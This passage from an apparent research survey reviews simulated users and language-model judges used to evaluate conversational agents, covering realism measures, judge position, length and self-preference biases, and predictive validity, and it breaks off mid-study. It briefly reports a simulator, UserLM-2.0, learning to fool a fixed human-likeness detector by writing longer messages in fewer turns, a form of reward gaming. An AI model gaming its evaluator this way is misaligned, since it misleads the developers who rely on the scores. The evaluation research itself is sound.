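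Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, argue that copying people's wording misses what they think. Someone who dislikes an idea might write "bad idea" or make a sarcastic joke, so a model can learn the person's style and still express the wrong opinion. They trained a model to describe a person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating before writing the reply, and rewarded it when these descriptions fitted the person's real reply. On six collections of real messages, the model scored on average 16.3% higher than the best alternative, but its average score was only 13.2 out of 100.

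In a separate test, 111 people wrote replies to Reddit posts and compared them with replies from three models. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, against 30.6% for the model it started from.

Neither UserLM nor HumanLM did well as a τ-bench customer. UserLM's index was 62.0, and the version of HumanLM trained on Reddit opinions scored 46.9, the lowest of all 31 models. UserLM used nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per turn as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with these models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following complex briefs rather than to realism.

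These results are better evidence about moving a model from one setting to another than about the training methods. For example, people commenting on a stranger's family quarrel don't need to give an order number. UserLM did much better in a setting closer to its training data. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 1,000 real chatbot conversations on subjects from travel to job applications. To match the kinds of feedback real users gave, UserLM would have had to change about 7% of its feedback, compared with 25% to 45% for the prompted models. UserLM had some advantages, because part of the comparison data came from the same collection as its training data, and the software limited its messages to 25 words.

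Real users in that study wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. It also revealed more about its invented life. A detailed persona can make leakage worse because the model tends to mention each part of the description.

UserLM-2.0, a successor to UserLM, is meant to write natural messages while staying on task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave it one reward for conveying the task and another for fooling a classifier trained to recognise simulated users. When the classifier stayed fixed, the model soon learned to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so Gul and colleagues retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

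A conversation counts as valid if the simulated user covers at least 80% of the task, ends the conversation, makes no gross errors and passes a naturalness test, in which at least one of three detectors must classify its messages as human. UserLM-2.0 achieved this in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier model. This is a large improvement, but more than half of its conversations still fail. The naturalness test is also lenient because it requires only one detector, although the much larger GPT-5.6-Sol passed it in only 10.2% of conversations. The detectors process only the user's messages, so they can't measure whether a reply suits the agent's question.

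### Shoppers and a deliberately bad assistant

A simulated user may imitate people well with the agent it learned from but badly with a new one. This is a serious weakness because developers use simulated users mainly to test new agents. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected data at Google to measure this weakness. They paid 897 participants to shop for clothes as if for themselves, in 4,146 conversations. They secretly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to an assistant designed to misunderstand requests and search badly. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

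Meshi and colleagues tested three simulated shoppers based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to keep its messages short and to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations at each turn. They trained the third on the human conversations. They measured realism in three ways.

The first comparison used statistics such as message length and the share of recommendations that shoppers accepted. The two simulated shoppers that had learned from human conversations were closer to people than the one that had only a prompt, but they still differed measurably. Separate groups of people did not differ on these measures, so ordinary variation between people doesn't explain the gap.

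A classifier trained to estimate the probability that a person had written a conversation gave simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 and was right about 99% of the time. A much simpler program that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. Vocabulary was therefore enough to identify most of the simulated shoppers, though it may have little effect on the agent.

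The human-likeness score also depends heavily on the classifier's training data. A classifier trained to recognise only the prompted shopper gave the shopper trained on human conversations an average of 0.963, which would make it look almost perfectly human. A classifier trained on examples that included that shopper gave it 0.000. Readers can't interpret a high score without knowing how the classifier was trained.

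The last test, which Meshi and colleagues call counterfactual validation, comes closest to what a developer needs. Two simulated shoppers learned only from people's conversations with the good assistant, and a third had only a prompt. All three then talked to the bad assistant. The two that had learned from people became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as the human participants had. The one with only a prompt stayed unnaturally patient. The test covers only one kind of bad assistant, and a simulated shopper that reacts realistically to poor search results might still tolerate fifteen needless questions.

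Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary for Google also titled *ConvApparel*, say that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulated user must be to train a good agent. They propose training agents with these simulated shoppers and then testing the agents with people.

### What a better prompt can fix

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest remedy, but its results are mixed. *AutoSim* (2026) tested it on simulated search engine users. With the default prompt, the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Researchers told the simulator to be brief, revised the prompt repeatedly and showed it examples of real messages. These changes shifted the averages, but with every prompt, a classifier given one real and one simulated session could still identify the simulated one at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

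A study that compared 31 models with people on τ-bench also tested a persona prompt written to address the gaps it had found. GPT-5-mini was instructed to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 with this prompt.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
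| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns with hedging | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns with dashes | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of plan | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| ECE | – | 18 points | 29 points |

The persona prompt did make GPT-5-mini less polite and less likely to say everything at the start. The index fell mainly because the score for reactions to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1 and the ECE rose. The lower score exaggerates the change in behaviour, because these reactions are rare and the formula compares proportions. When emotional words go from 1.3% of turns to 0.7%, similarity on that measure falls from 100 to 70, although fewer than one turn in a hundred has changed. The higher ECE is more worrying, because it means the agent's results with simulated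 users moved further from its results with people.

*Lost in Simulation* gave the simulated customer a nationality, for example by telling it that its name was Ramesh and it came from Mumbai. The ECE fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. The researchers also regrouped the tasks by difficulty each time, so these changes may reflect unstable difficulty levels as much as any effect of the prompt.

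A prompt that targets one specific fault may work better. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, limiting what the simulated user was supposed to know made its behavior depend again on whether the assistant disagreed with it, while showing it real examples didn't help. In a test of clarifying questions, the prompt could similarly tell the simulated customer which facts it doesn't know, such as its order number, rather than asking it to sound uncertain. Designers could then check the prompt against conversations with people who had no part in shaping it.

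## One model judging another model's dialogue

A program can check whether a refund went to the right account, but not whether the agent's questions were clear or worth answering. Many designers use a language model to judge that. The argument for replacing people with simulated users depends on the judge scoring dialogues as people would.

Judges do four different jobs, and a model that is good at one may be bad at another.

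| Job | What the judge reads | What it might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the result | The agent's final answer and a reference | Whether the two mean the same thing |
| Rating the transcript | The whole dialogue | Whether each question was relevant |
| Rating the experience | The dialogue, as if the judge were the user | Whether the user would come back |
| Checking the simulated user | The user's messages and instructions | Whether the user spoke too soon |

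An evaluator can check a database to see whether a refund went through, and a careful reader with the brief can tell whether the simulated user revealed something early. But only the person who used the agent can say whether it was pleasant to deal with. A model judge has to guess that from the transcript, which doesn't record how long the user waited or how tired they were of answering questions.

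### Amazon's three-agent framework

Zhao and colleagues at Amazon designed a supply-chain test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the agent, the user and the judge. The judge decides whether the agent's final question means the same as the complete question the simulated user had in mind. It grades most other qualities from 1 to 5. For completeness, it deducts one point for each detail the agent should have clarified but didn't.

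Across 200 dialogues, the judge found that the agent had arrived at the right question 87% of the time. It gave the agent's questions an average of 4.48 for relevance. The lowest grade, 3.75, was for handling requests the system couldn't fulfil, such as a forecast for "experimental raw materials".

The judge depends on its reference, the complete question, to catch one kind of failure. In one example, the agent asked which month the user was interested in, and the simulated user, whose instructions sometimes told it to be evasive, answered "the upcoming summer month". The agent accepted this, although it could mean June, July or August. The judge could fail the agent because the complete question specified June 2025. Without that reference, the judge would have had to detect the ambiguity itself, which the agent, running on the same model, had failed to do.

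Zhao and colleagues had one author grade 50 of the dialogues for completeness, and the judge's grades correlated with that author's at 0.87. This is encouraging, but completeness is probably the easiest quality to grade, because the judge can compare the agent's questions with a list of missing details. The author also knew the marking scheme thoroughly, unlike most users. Correlation doesn't measure leniency, so a judge that gave every dialogue one point too many would still have a perfect correlation. No person checked the relevance grades or the 87% success rate.

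### Three copies of one judge

In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to get the variety of a crowd of human raters from a single model. Their system writes clarifying questions for search topics from ClariQ, simulates the user's answers and then rates both. The raters are three copies of GPT-4o with different prompts and temperatures, acting as a strict, a typical and a lenient judge. Each copy grades a question from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including clarity and usefulness, and the system averages the grades.

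To check the panel, 30 crowd workers ranked questions from five sources, four of them language models and one the human-written questions in ClariQ. The panel and the workers both ranked GPT-4 sampled at several temperatures best and the human-written questions worst, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. A random ranking would match the workers' best and worst one time in 20.

The panel gave GPT-4's questions 8.4 for usefulness and the human ones 4.2. Siro and colleagues point out that human workers also ranked the human questions last, so the panel didn't prefer GPT-4's questions merely because they came from a related model. This is a fair defense of the order, but the workers ranked the questions rather than grading them, so their rankings can't confirm that the gap is nearly as wide as the panel's scores suggest.

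In a second check, 18 workers compared simulated answers with human ones and could rate the two as equal. The table shows how often the panel's verdict matched the workers'.

| Quality | Panel matched people | Agreement within the panel (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 75% | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 73% | 0.68 |
| Usefulness | 68% | 0.62 |
| Naturalness | 53% | 0.81 |

Naturalness was the quality on which the three copies in the panel agreed most with each other and least with people. People called the two answers equally natural in 34% of cases, while the panel did so in only 7%. The panel and people agreed in 53% of cases, which is a poor result given that random choices in those proportions would match about a third of the time.

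The agreement within the panel therefore says little about its accuracy. Averaging several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the error of an average of three has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 (1 + 2\rho)}{3}$$

With three independent judges, ρ is 0 and the variance falls by two thirds. With three copies of one model, ρ could easily be 0.9, and the variance would then fall by only 7%. A new persona or temperature changes how harshly the model marks, but not its criteria for what sounds natural.

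Siro and colleagues also added each answer to the search query and measured how well a search engine then ranked the relevant documents. The human answers did better on almost every measure with all four search methods, although both the workers and the panel had rated the simulated answers about as highly as the human ones. One likely reason is that people reuse words from the original query, which helps the search engine but doesn't make an answer look better to a reader.

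### Position and length

A judge has position bias if it favours a response because of where it appears. To measure this, researchers show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and calculate

$$\text{position bias} = \left| P(\text{first}) - 0.5 \right|$$

where P(first) is the share of verdicts that go to the response shown first. An unbiased judge scores 0, and one that always picks the same position scores 0.5. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. The scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position about 69% of the time.

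Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two most biased judges, also gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran them again. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdicts every time, so getting the same grades on a rerun doesn't tell a developer whether they are right.

A low score on one task doesn't carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.004 on chatbot answers. In *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges choose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw, it was among the models most affected by the order of the options. When it chose correctly, its explanation usually identified the flaw, so the order could sway it even on flaws it could find. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041 on chatbot answers. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and that was the second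 position in 794 of them.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce a judge's position bias, but the evidence conflicts on how much. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found DeepSeek-V3.2 almost immune in its thinking mode, while Norman and colleagues measured a bias score of 0.094 for the same model, the third-highest in their group. The safest approach is to show every pair in both orders and count a win only when the judge picks the same response both times. When the judge grades one dialogue at a time, as in the Amazon test, position bias can't favor one agent over another.

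Length bias, the tendency to prefer longer text whatever its content, can also affect a single grade. An agent that asks six questions produces a longer transcript than one that asks two, and a judge with this bias might mistake the extra turns for thoroughness. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between a response's extra length and the judge's verdict was at most about 0.01 for all 21 models.

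*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this more directly, using pairs of answers in which one was padded. Three of its five judges, including one based on Llama, preferred the padded answer. Claude leaned towards the shorter answer, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. The two results are compatible, because ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so a simple correlation can miss a preference that shows up in a padding test. But neither experiment used dialogues with clarifying questions, so they don't show how a judge treats an agent that asks too many.

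### Preferring its own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from the same model. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating self-preference from real differences in quality. For example, a model paired with a much weaker one should prefer its own answer every time.

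Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the bias is

$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where r_own is the rank that the answer's own model gave it and r̄_others is the average rank from the other seven. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, D is 2. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured themselves. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly.

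The formula slightly overstates the bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven down, which makes the outside ranks worse. If every judge were equally biased, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places rather than 1.22.

The same models then played doctors questioning a simulated patient in 200 scenarios. This is much closer to a test of clarification, since the doctor has to find out what the patient knows. Self-preference in these dialogues was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change with the length of the dialogue. With eight doctors ranked, a shift of half a place could change the order of two that are close together.

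These figures show that judges differ predictably, but not that the own-model judge is always wrong. A model that knows about a drug interaction the other seven have missed would correctly rank its own answer higher. More likely, a model writes what it considers a good answer and then judges by the same standard, which would produce self-preference even if it didn't recognize its own work.

Recognising its own output may strengthen a judge's self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own output even when they graded it against fixed criteria, and more strongly when they identified it as their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges graded anonymous selections instead of written text. When the selections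 were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, whoever had made them. A selection carries little of a model's style, so these results are consistent if the bias comes mainly from the way a model writes. An agent's questions are written text, so some bias is likely when a model judges its own dialogues.

### When all three roles share a reading

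A more serious problem arises when the agent, the simulated user and the judge come from the same model family, because they may all interpret a request the same way. Suppose everyone in a company's pay department uses "top earners" to mean the people with the highest total pay, including bonuses. In the brief for the simulated user, the designer writes only that it wants the ten top earners, and the model takes this to mean the people with the highest base salaries.

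The model playing the agent detects no ambiguity in the request and lists the ten highest base salaries. The same model, playing the user, accepts the list, although someone from the pay department would have rejected it at once. It also gives full marks as the judge, because the dialogue is short and polite and the user appears to have got what they wanted.

If three unrelated models each had a 20% chance of missing the ambiguity, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if they always shared the same reading. The rate for related models lies between the two. More dialogues with the same models wouldn't expose the mistake, because the models would agree in the same way each time.

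A reference answer helps only if someone has noticed the ambiguity and written it down. When a language model also writes the tasks or lists their hidden details, any ambiguity it misses is left out, and agents can't lose marks for ignoring it.

Ansari and colleagues had a Mistral model play the patient so that it wouldn't come from the same family as any of the doctor or judge models. The precaution is sensible, but they didn't compare it with using a patient from the same family, so their results can't show how much difference it made. Models from different companies may also interpret a dialogue the same way, since they learn from much of the same text.

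### Rating the experience from the outside

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which compared people and models as τ-bench customers, also tested judges on the third job. After each conversation, participants answered a survey about the agent, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions.

| Question | Number of options | GPT-5.1's average minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 |
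| Would you use the agent again? | 5 | +0.83 |
| Did the agent complete your task? | 5 | −0.15 |

On human-likeness, where the options were no, partially and yes, GPT-5.1's grades were on average more than a full step higher than people's. On task completion, they were slightly lower. Subtracting a constant from every grade wouldn't fix this, because the size and direction of the error vary from one question to the next.

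The agent ran on GPT-5.2, a model closely related to the judge, so self-preference may have contributed. The researchers say that other models showed similar patterns, which suggests self-preference isn't the whole explanation. Participants had also spent time getting the agent to do what they wanted, while the judge only read about it.

#### The verifier and the customer

τ-bench's verifier is a program, so prose style doesn't affect its verdicts, but human judges often disagreed with it. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it failed (roughly 127 of 180) to be successes, and 33% of the conversations it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

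At face value, people were no more likely to report success when the verifier passed the agent than when it failed the agent. This comparison is rough because the two percentages may not group the survey's five options in the same way. But people's ratings of efficiency, the number of clarifying questions and the overall experience were also nearly identical for passes and failures.

Some of the disagreement arises because the customer is mistaken. Someone who hears that their exchange has gone through will usually believe it, even if the agent has ordered the wrong version. In other cases the verifier may be too strict, because it accepts only one final state of the database when another might have satisfied the customer. Customers and the verifier also treat refusals differently. When participants said that company policy had prevented the task and the agent had explained this clearly,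 the verifier passed the agent in 81% of cases for doing its job, even though the customer didn't get what they wanted, such as a refund.

The researchers correctly conclude that the binary reward doesn't measure what people value, but people's ratings can't show whether the agent changed the right order. A test therefore needs the verifier to establish what the agent did and people to say what the agent was like to deal with. GPT-5.1's ratings are a poor replacement for people's.

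### Words and logged actions

A judge can pass a simulated user that never performed a required action, even though checking a user against written instructions looks like the easiest job for a judge. Jain and Sandhu used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge for UserProxyBench, and they could test it on the phone-support tasks, where a log records everything the simulated customer does to its phone. In 54 of 658 dialogues, the customer never performed an action that the task required, such as changing a setting. In 23 of those 54, the judge passed the customer on every criterion.

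Some of these may not be the judge's errors. If the agent never told the customer to change the setting, the customer did nothing wrong by leaving it alone. But in 20 dialogues, the judge applied a criterion that directly concerned the missing action and still passed the customer. The judge may have treated a customer's statement that it had taken the action as evidence that it had.

Adding the logged actions to the score would have lowered role adherence on the phone tasks by 0.9 to 7.0 points, depending on the user model, without changing the ranking of the seven models. The judge was therefore good enough to choose between these simulated users, but it overstated how well each of them kept to its role. The other task sets had no such log, so the number of errors the judge made there is unknown.

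### Judges that matched people on average

The best evidence in favour of model judges comes from SimulatorArena. Dou and colleagues had five models rate conversations between people and nine assistants, then compared the models' ratings with the people's own. No simulated users were involved, so their faults could not affect the result. GPT-4o agreed with people most closely. Its ratings of the interaction correlated with theirs at 0.83 for mathematics tutoring and 0.89 for document writing, and its ratings of the finished documents correlated at 0.83.

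They also looked for self-preference and found none in any of the five raters. For tutoring, GPT-4o gave its highest average rating to the assistant that ran on GPT-4o, but so did three of the other raters.

This is encouraging for developers who want to compare assistants, but it doesn't contradict the results for GPT-5.1. The correlations are between averages for 27 groups of about 16 conversations each, such as one assistant's conversations about blog posts. Averaging cancels out a lot of noise. A rater could get a single conversation badly wrong, or rate every assistant far too highly, and still have a correlation of 0.89.

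Part of the task was also easy. In the document conversations, people rated all the assistants about equally except for two small Phi-3 models, which they rated lower. A rater that put the six Phi-3 groups at the bottom and ordered the other 21 at random would have an average rank correlation with people of about 0.52. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.89 is much higher, so the model can detect finer differences, but that figure overstates how well it separates assistants of similar quality.

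The check for self-preference is less sensitive than the one Ansari and colleagues used. If GPT-4o's assistant was already the best, GPT-4o, as the judge, could have raised that assistant's rating by half a point without changing the order. The check does rule out a bias strong enough to rank a mediocre assistant first.

### How a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking

Researchers who validate a judge usually report how often it agrees with people. Norman and colleagues warn that this overstates a judge's skill, because some agreement comes from chance. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, for instance, the GPT-5 judge that screened the human conversations agreed with a researcher on 43 of 51, or 84%. But the judge passed 36 of them and the researcher passed 40, and two raters who passed that many at random would agree about 62% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects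 for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.6$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Even a corrected figure is an average over all the agents, and a judge can be more lenient with some agents than with others. Suppose agent A truly succeeds in 60% of its dialogues and agent B in 55%. When B fails, it apologises warmly and gives a neat summary of what it has done. The judge recognises 90% of successes for both agents, but it passes 10% of A's failures and 30% of B's. If p is the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it passes, an agent's score is

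$$S = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes that the judge passes | 0.9 × 60% = 54% | 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% |
| Failures that the judge passes | 0.1 × 40% = 4% | 0.3 × 45% = 13.5% |
| Score | 58% | 63% |

B now leads by five points, although it is actually five points worse. If both agents had the same number of dialogues, the judge would be right about 85.5% of them, which most papers would report as good agreement. Testing more dialogues would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

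The judge's overall error rate matters less here than the difference between its error rates for the two agents. If it also passed 10% of B's failures, B would score 54% and A would keep its lead. B overtakes A once the judge passes more than about 19% of B's failures. Self-preference could cause this difference if B ran on the same model as the judge. It could also arise if the judge favors long, polite summaries and B writes more of them.

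A developer can correct the scores by having people label some of each agent's dialogues and estimating s and f separately for each. The true success rate is then

$$p = \frac{S - f}{s - f}$$

For B, this gives (0.63 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 55%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates that go into it. Even if the developer knew everything else exactly, people would have to identify about 225 failures from each agent to distinguish A's five-point lead clearly from chance, which would mean labelling at least 500 dialogues per agent.

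## Whether simulated scores predict scores with people

Predictive validity is how well an agent's scores with simulated users predict its scores with real people. Researchers can measure it by testing the same agents with both and comparing the results, without first deciding how lifelike the simulated users are. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from content validity, which is whether simulated conversations resemble real ones. The two don't always improve together. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that a persona can make a simulated user behave more like people while moving the agent's results further from those with people, because the persona also changes how cooperative the user is or how hard the task becomes.

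Suppose that in simulation, agent A handles 75% of requests like "list the top earners" and agent B handles 70%. A developer might conclude that A would also beat B with people, or that A would handle 75% of people's requests. The developer might also train A until it scores 85% in simulation and expect it to serve people better. Each conclusion requires a more realistic simulated user than the one before. If the simulated user inflates every agent's score equally, the ranking is still right but the scores are too high. Training can also teach an agent to exploit flaws in the simulated user, so its score can rise without it serving people better.

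### Ranking nine assistants

Dou and colleagues built SimulatorArena partly to test whether simulated users rank assistants as people do. For nearly all of its 909 tutoring and writing conversations between people and assistants, they had GPT-4o play the person, with the same assistant and the same problem or topic. GPT-4o also rated the simulated conversations on the 1-to-10 scale that people had used.

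When given an ordinary prompt to play a student, GPT-4o wrote about 90 words per message to its tutor, while people wrote about 16. Dou and colleagues therefore gave it a profile of the person it was playing. Depending on the version, the profile covered the mathematics the person understood, their preferences about the document, their writing habits, and their interaction style, such as how often they asked for explanations. A profile with only interaction style worked best for tutoring, and the full profile worked best for document writing.

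The profiles raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing, at less than 3% of the cost of using people. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) However, these correlations don't compare nine assistants. They compare 27 groups per task, each combining an assistant with a level of difficulty or a type of document. Dou and colleagues also give the correlations for single conversations and for whole assistants:

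| What the correlation compares | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The last row is the relevant one for a developer choosing an assistant. In tutoring, even simulated users without profiles ranked the assistants almost as people did. In writing, no version of the simulated user reached a correlation above 0.47, and with only nine assistants, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

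The weak result in writing may be due to how close the assistants' ratings were, rather than to the simulated users. Apart from the two Phi-3 models, the assistants' average ratings from people ranged only from 8.45 to 8.82, so a second group of people might also have ranked them differently. When Dou and colleagues used an ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps between ratings, the result for the full profile was 0.93. Simulation could therefore identify the clearly weak assistants, but the experiment can't show whether it could rank the good ones.

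The order of the top assistants is also not a reliable ranking on the leaderboard that Dou and colleagues made with their best simulated users, because the scores are close and the samples are small. In writing, 17 of the 18 assistants have interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. In tutoring, GPT-5 leads with 8.89, 0.05 ahead of GPT-4o. Each assistant was tested on only 50 mathematics problems and 51 document topics.

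#### Profiles that contain part of the answer

Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the conversation whose rating they were trying to predict. If a poor tutor leaves someone confused and annoyed, the profile may describe a person who struggles with the concepts and expresses frustration. GPT-4o then acts out that confusion, and the rater gives the tutor a low score. The prediction is correct partly because the profile already contained evidence of how the conversation went.

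A developer with a new assistant has no such conversation to draw on. For the leaderboard, Dou and colleagues gave every assistant the same fixed set of profiles. This is fairer, but the correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 don't apply to that procedure. A better check would take a person's profile from a conversation with one assistant and use it to predict that person's rating of another assistant. The data might allow this, since the workers averaged more than eight conversations each.

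In the main experiments, GPT-4o extracted the profiles, played the users and rated the conversations, and it was also one of the nine assistants. Dou and colleagues found no self-preference when it rated conversations with people, but that doesn't rule out its misjudging conversations in which it also plays the user. When four other models played the user instead, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.73 in tutoring and 0.60 to 0.74 in writing, so the result doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o playing that role.

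### Right on average, wrong about individuals

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided circular profiles by using what people had written about themselves two years earlier. In the study, 530 participants from 52 countries talked to four versions of a language model side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. One version was a standard model, and another received a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were trained on human preferences, one of them also on the participant's own preferences. GPT-4o then played the role of each participant in the same experiment.

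Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as people did, and the two sets of estimated model strengths correlated at 0.98. But individual simulated participants predicted poorly the choices of the people they represented. They picked the same favourite as the person in 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing, and ordered roughly 56% of pairs of models the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. People's own numerical ratings, given in the same sitting, matched their favourite in 68.8% of trials and their order in roughly 78% of pairs.

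When researchers average over 1,855 trials, individual differences cancel out, so even a weak tendency shared by people and simulated participants can put the models in the right order. One such tendency was a preference for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 15% higher odds that people ranked a model first, and the effect was about the same in simulation. The two models that people liked best also wrote the longest answers. Simulation may therefore have got the order partly right because of answer length, which wouldn't help a developer compare two agents whose answers are equally long.

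*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones at Nubank, a financial company. Four successive versions of Nubank's agent had answered questions about card deliveries in Brazil. A language model judged 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones per version on the same five criteria. Based on scores from Snowglobe, a commercial simulator, the best and worst versions were ranked correctly, but the middle two were swapped. This ranking put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. Based on scores from a simpler simulated customer, GPT-5.6-sol following a prompt, the best version ranked last.

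Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the contrast between the two simulators is a reason to doubt rankings produced by prompting a capable model to play the customer.

### Scores in a medical study

A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the public needs to know how many people it would help, which a ranking can't show. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches. Doctors had determined the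 correct answers in advance.

Bean and colleagues also gave the descriptions directly to the models. They then replaced the participants with a language model, which they told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult the same three chatbots. They ran ten conversations for each of the ten descriptions with each chatbot, 300 in all.

| | Chatbot alone | Simulated patients with a chatbot | People with a chatbot |
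|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

Tests with simulated patients gave scores closer to those of real people than tests without a user did, but they still overstated how often people named a relevant condition by at least 26 percentage points. People who used a chatbot did worse on this than the control group. A health service that relied on the simulated score would have expected the chatbot to help most people identify a relevant condition.

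The simulated patients' scores also did not show which descriptions people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and description, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating human success on each description to simulated success. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one description than on another, people also did ten points better. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. A low slope is partly unavoidable, because simulated scores of 0% and 100% are further apart than human scores are likely to be. But for naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores had no detectable relation to the human ones. All these slopes are imprecise because there were only ten descriptions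 per chatbot.

People went wrong by leaving out symptoms and by not using relevant conditions the chatbots mentioned. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the person's first message left out important symptoms. Seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers.

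Clarifying questions can help when a user leaves out symptoms, but not when the user ignores the advice. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that accuracy falls when people describe their symptoms incompletely, but incomplete descriptions are only part of the explanation. A benchmark that scores what the agent tells the user, rather than what the user then does, would have counted many of these failures as successes.

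The participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them less well. The chatbots date from 2024, and current ones may get better results. The simulated patients received the same descriptions and used the same chatbots as the participants, so neither limitation makes the simulation more accurate.

### Training against a simulated user

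Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether an assistant that improves in simulation also improves with people. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users, keeping the training method and the judges that supplied the reward the same. One simulated user was an ordinary model instructed to play a person. Another, similar to UserLM, was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT.

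Then 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply.

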